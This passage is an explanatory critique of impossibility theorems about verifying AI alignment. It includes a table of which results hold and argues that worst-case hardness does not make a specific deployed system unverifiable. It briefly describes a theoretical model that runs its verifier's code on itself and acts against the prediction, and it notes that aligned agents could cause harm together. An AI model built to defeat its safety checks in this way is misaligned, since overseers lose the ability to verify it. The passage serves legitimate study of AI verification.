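Yao also argues that safe behaviour is too rare to find, because only one of all possible functions might be safe. With ten on-off inputs, there are about 10³⁰⁸ functions with a yes-or-no output, and only one of them outputs yes exactly when an odd number of inputs are on. A programmer can still write that function in one line, because neither programming nor training picks functions at random.

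### Worst-case inputs and worst-case systems

Großmann argues that alignment is not well defined, not solvable, and not sufficient for safety even if solved. The paper proves no new theorem, and its argument that alignment is not solvable relies partly on results from Alfonseca and colleagues, Agarwal, and Yao. Großmann accepts that these results do not make every restricted system hard to verify, but argues that worst-case analysis is still appropriate for anyone who wants general guarantees.

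"General" can describe a guarantee that covers every input to one system, which safety requires, or a procedure that works for every system, which the hardness theorems rule out. Yao defends worst-case analysis by arguing that capable AI systems seek out unusual situations. This is a reason to guard against the worst inputs, but it doesn't show that the system a developer builds is among the hardest to check.

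Großmann's other arguments do not depend on complexity theory. For example, individually aligned agents may still cause harm as a group, and a proof about one agent would not prevent this.

The table lists where the main theorems come from and whether they hold:

| Claim | Basis | Does it hold? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No algorithm predicts harm for every program (Alfonseca and colleagues) | Halting problem | Yes |
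| No algorithm decides alignment for every model (Melo and colleagues) | Rice's theorem | Yes |
| No algorithm decides whether an arbitrary agent ever misbehaves (Nayebi) | Halting problem | Yes |
| Sampling decides whether an agent is safe for a limited time (Nayebi) | New | Only if rare failures are acceptable |
| No fast verifier is sound and complete for all ReLU networks (Agarwal) | NP-hardness | Yes, if P ≠ NP |
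| Finitely many tests cannot certify behaviour on all inputs (Agarwal) | Standard limit on testing | Yes, if the verifier sees only outputs |
| No algorithm decides safety across all finite structures (Gumbau Mezquita) | Trakhtenbrot's theorem | Yes |
| No algorithm decides for every program whether a change preserves its safety status (Gumbau Mezquita) | Rice's theorem, applied to a new property | Yes, under three assumptions |
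| Only systems that stop changing can have a lasting certificate (Gumbau Mezquita) | New | No |
| Safe networks have measure zero (Yao) | New | No |

Mario Brcic and Roman Yampolskiy surveyed impossibility results in AI in 2023 and, according to Gumbau Mezquita, observed that such results share a method of proof, the self-referential construction behind the halting problem. Melo and colleagues give the example of a model that contains the verifier's code, runs it on itself and does the opposite of what the verifier predicts.

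These proofs take any verifier and construct a system on which it fails. No program can therefore certify every system, and that includes a superintelligent AI, because it would also be a program. The proofs don't show that any particular system is impossible to verify. A developer only needs to verify the system that will be deployed, and can design it to make this easier. CSER points out that engineers have proved an operating system correct, although no algorithm could do the same for every program.
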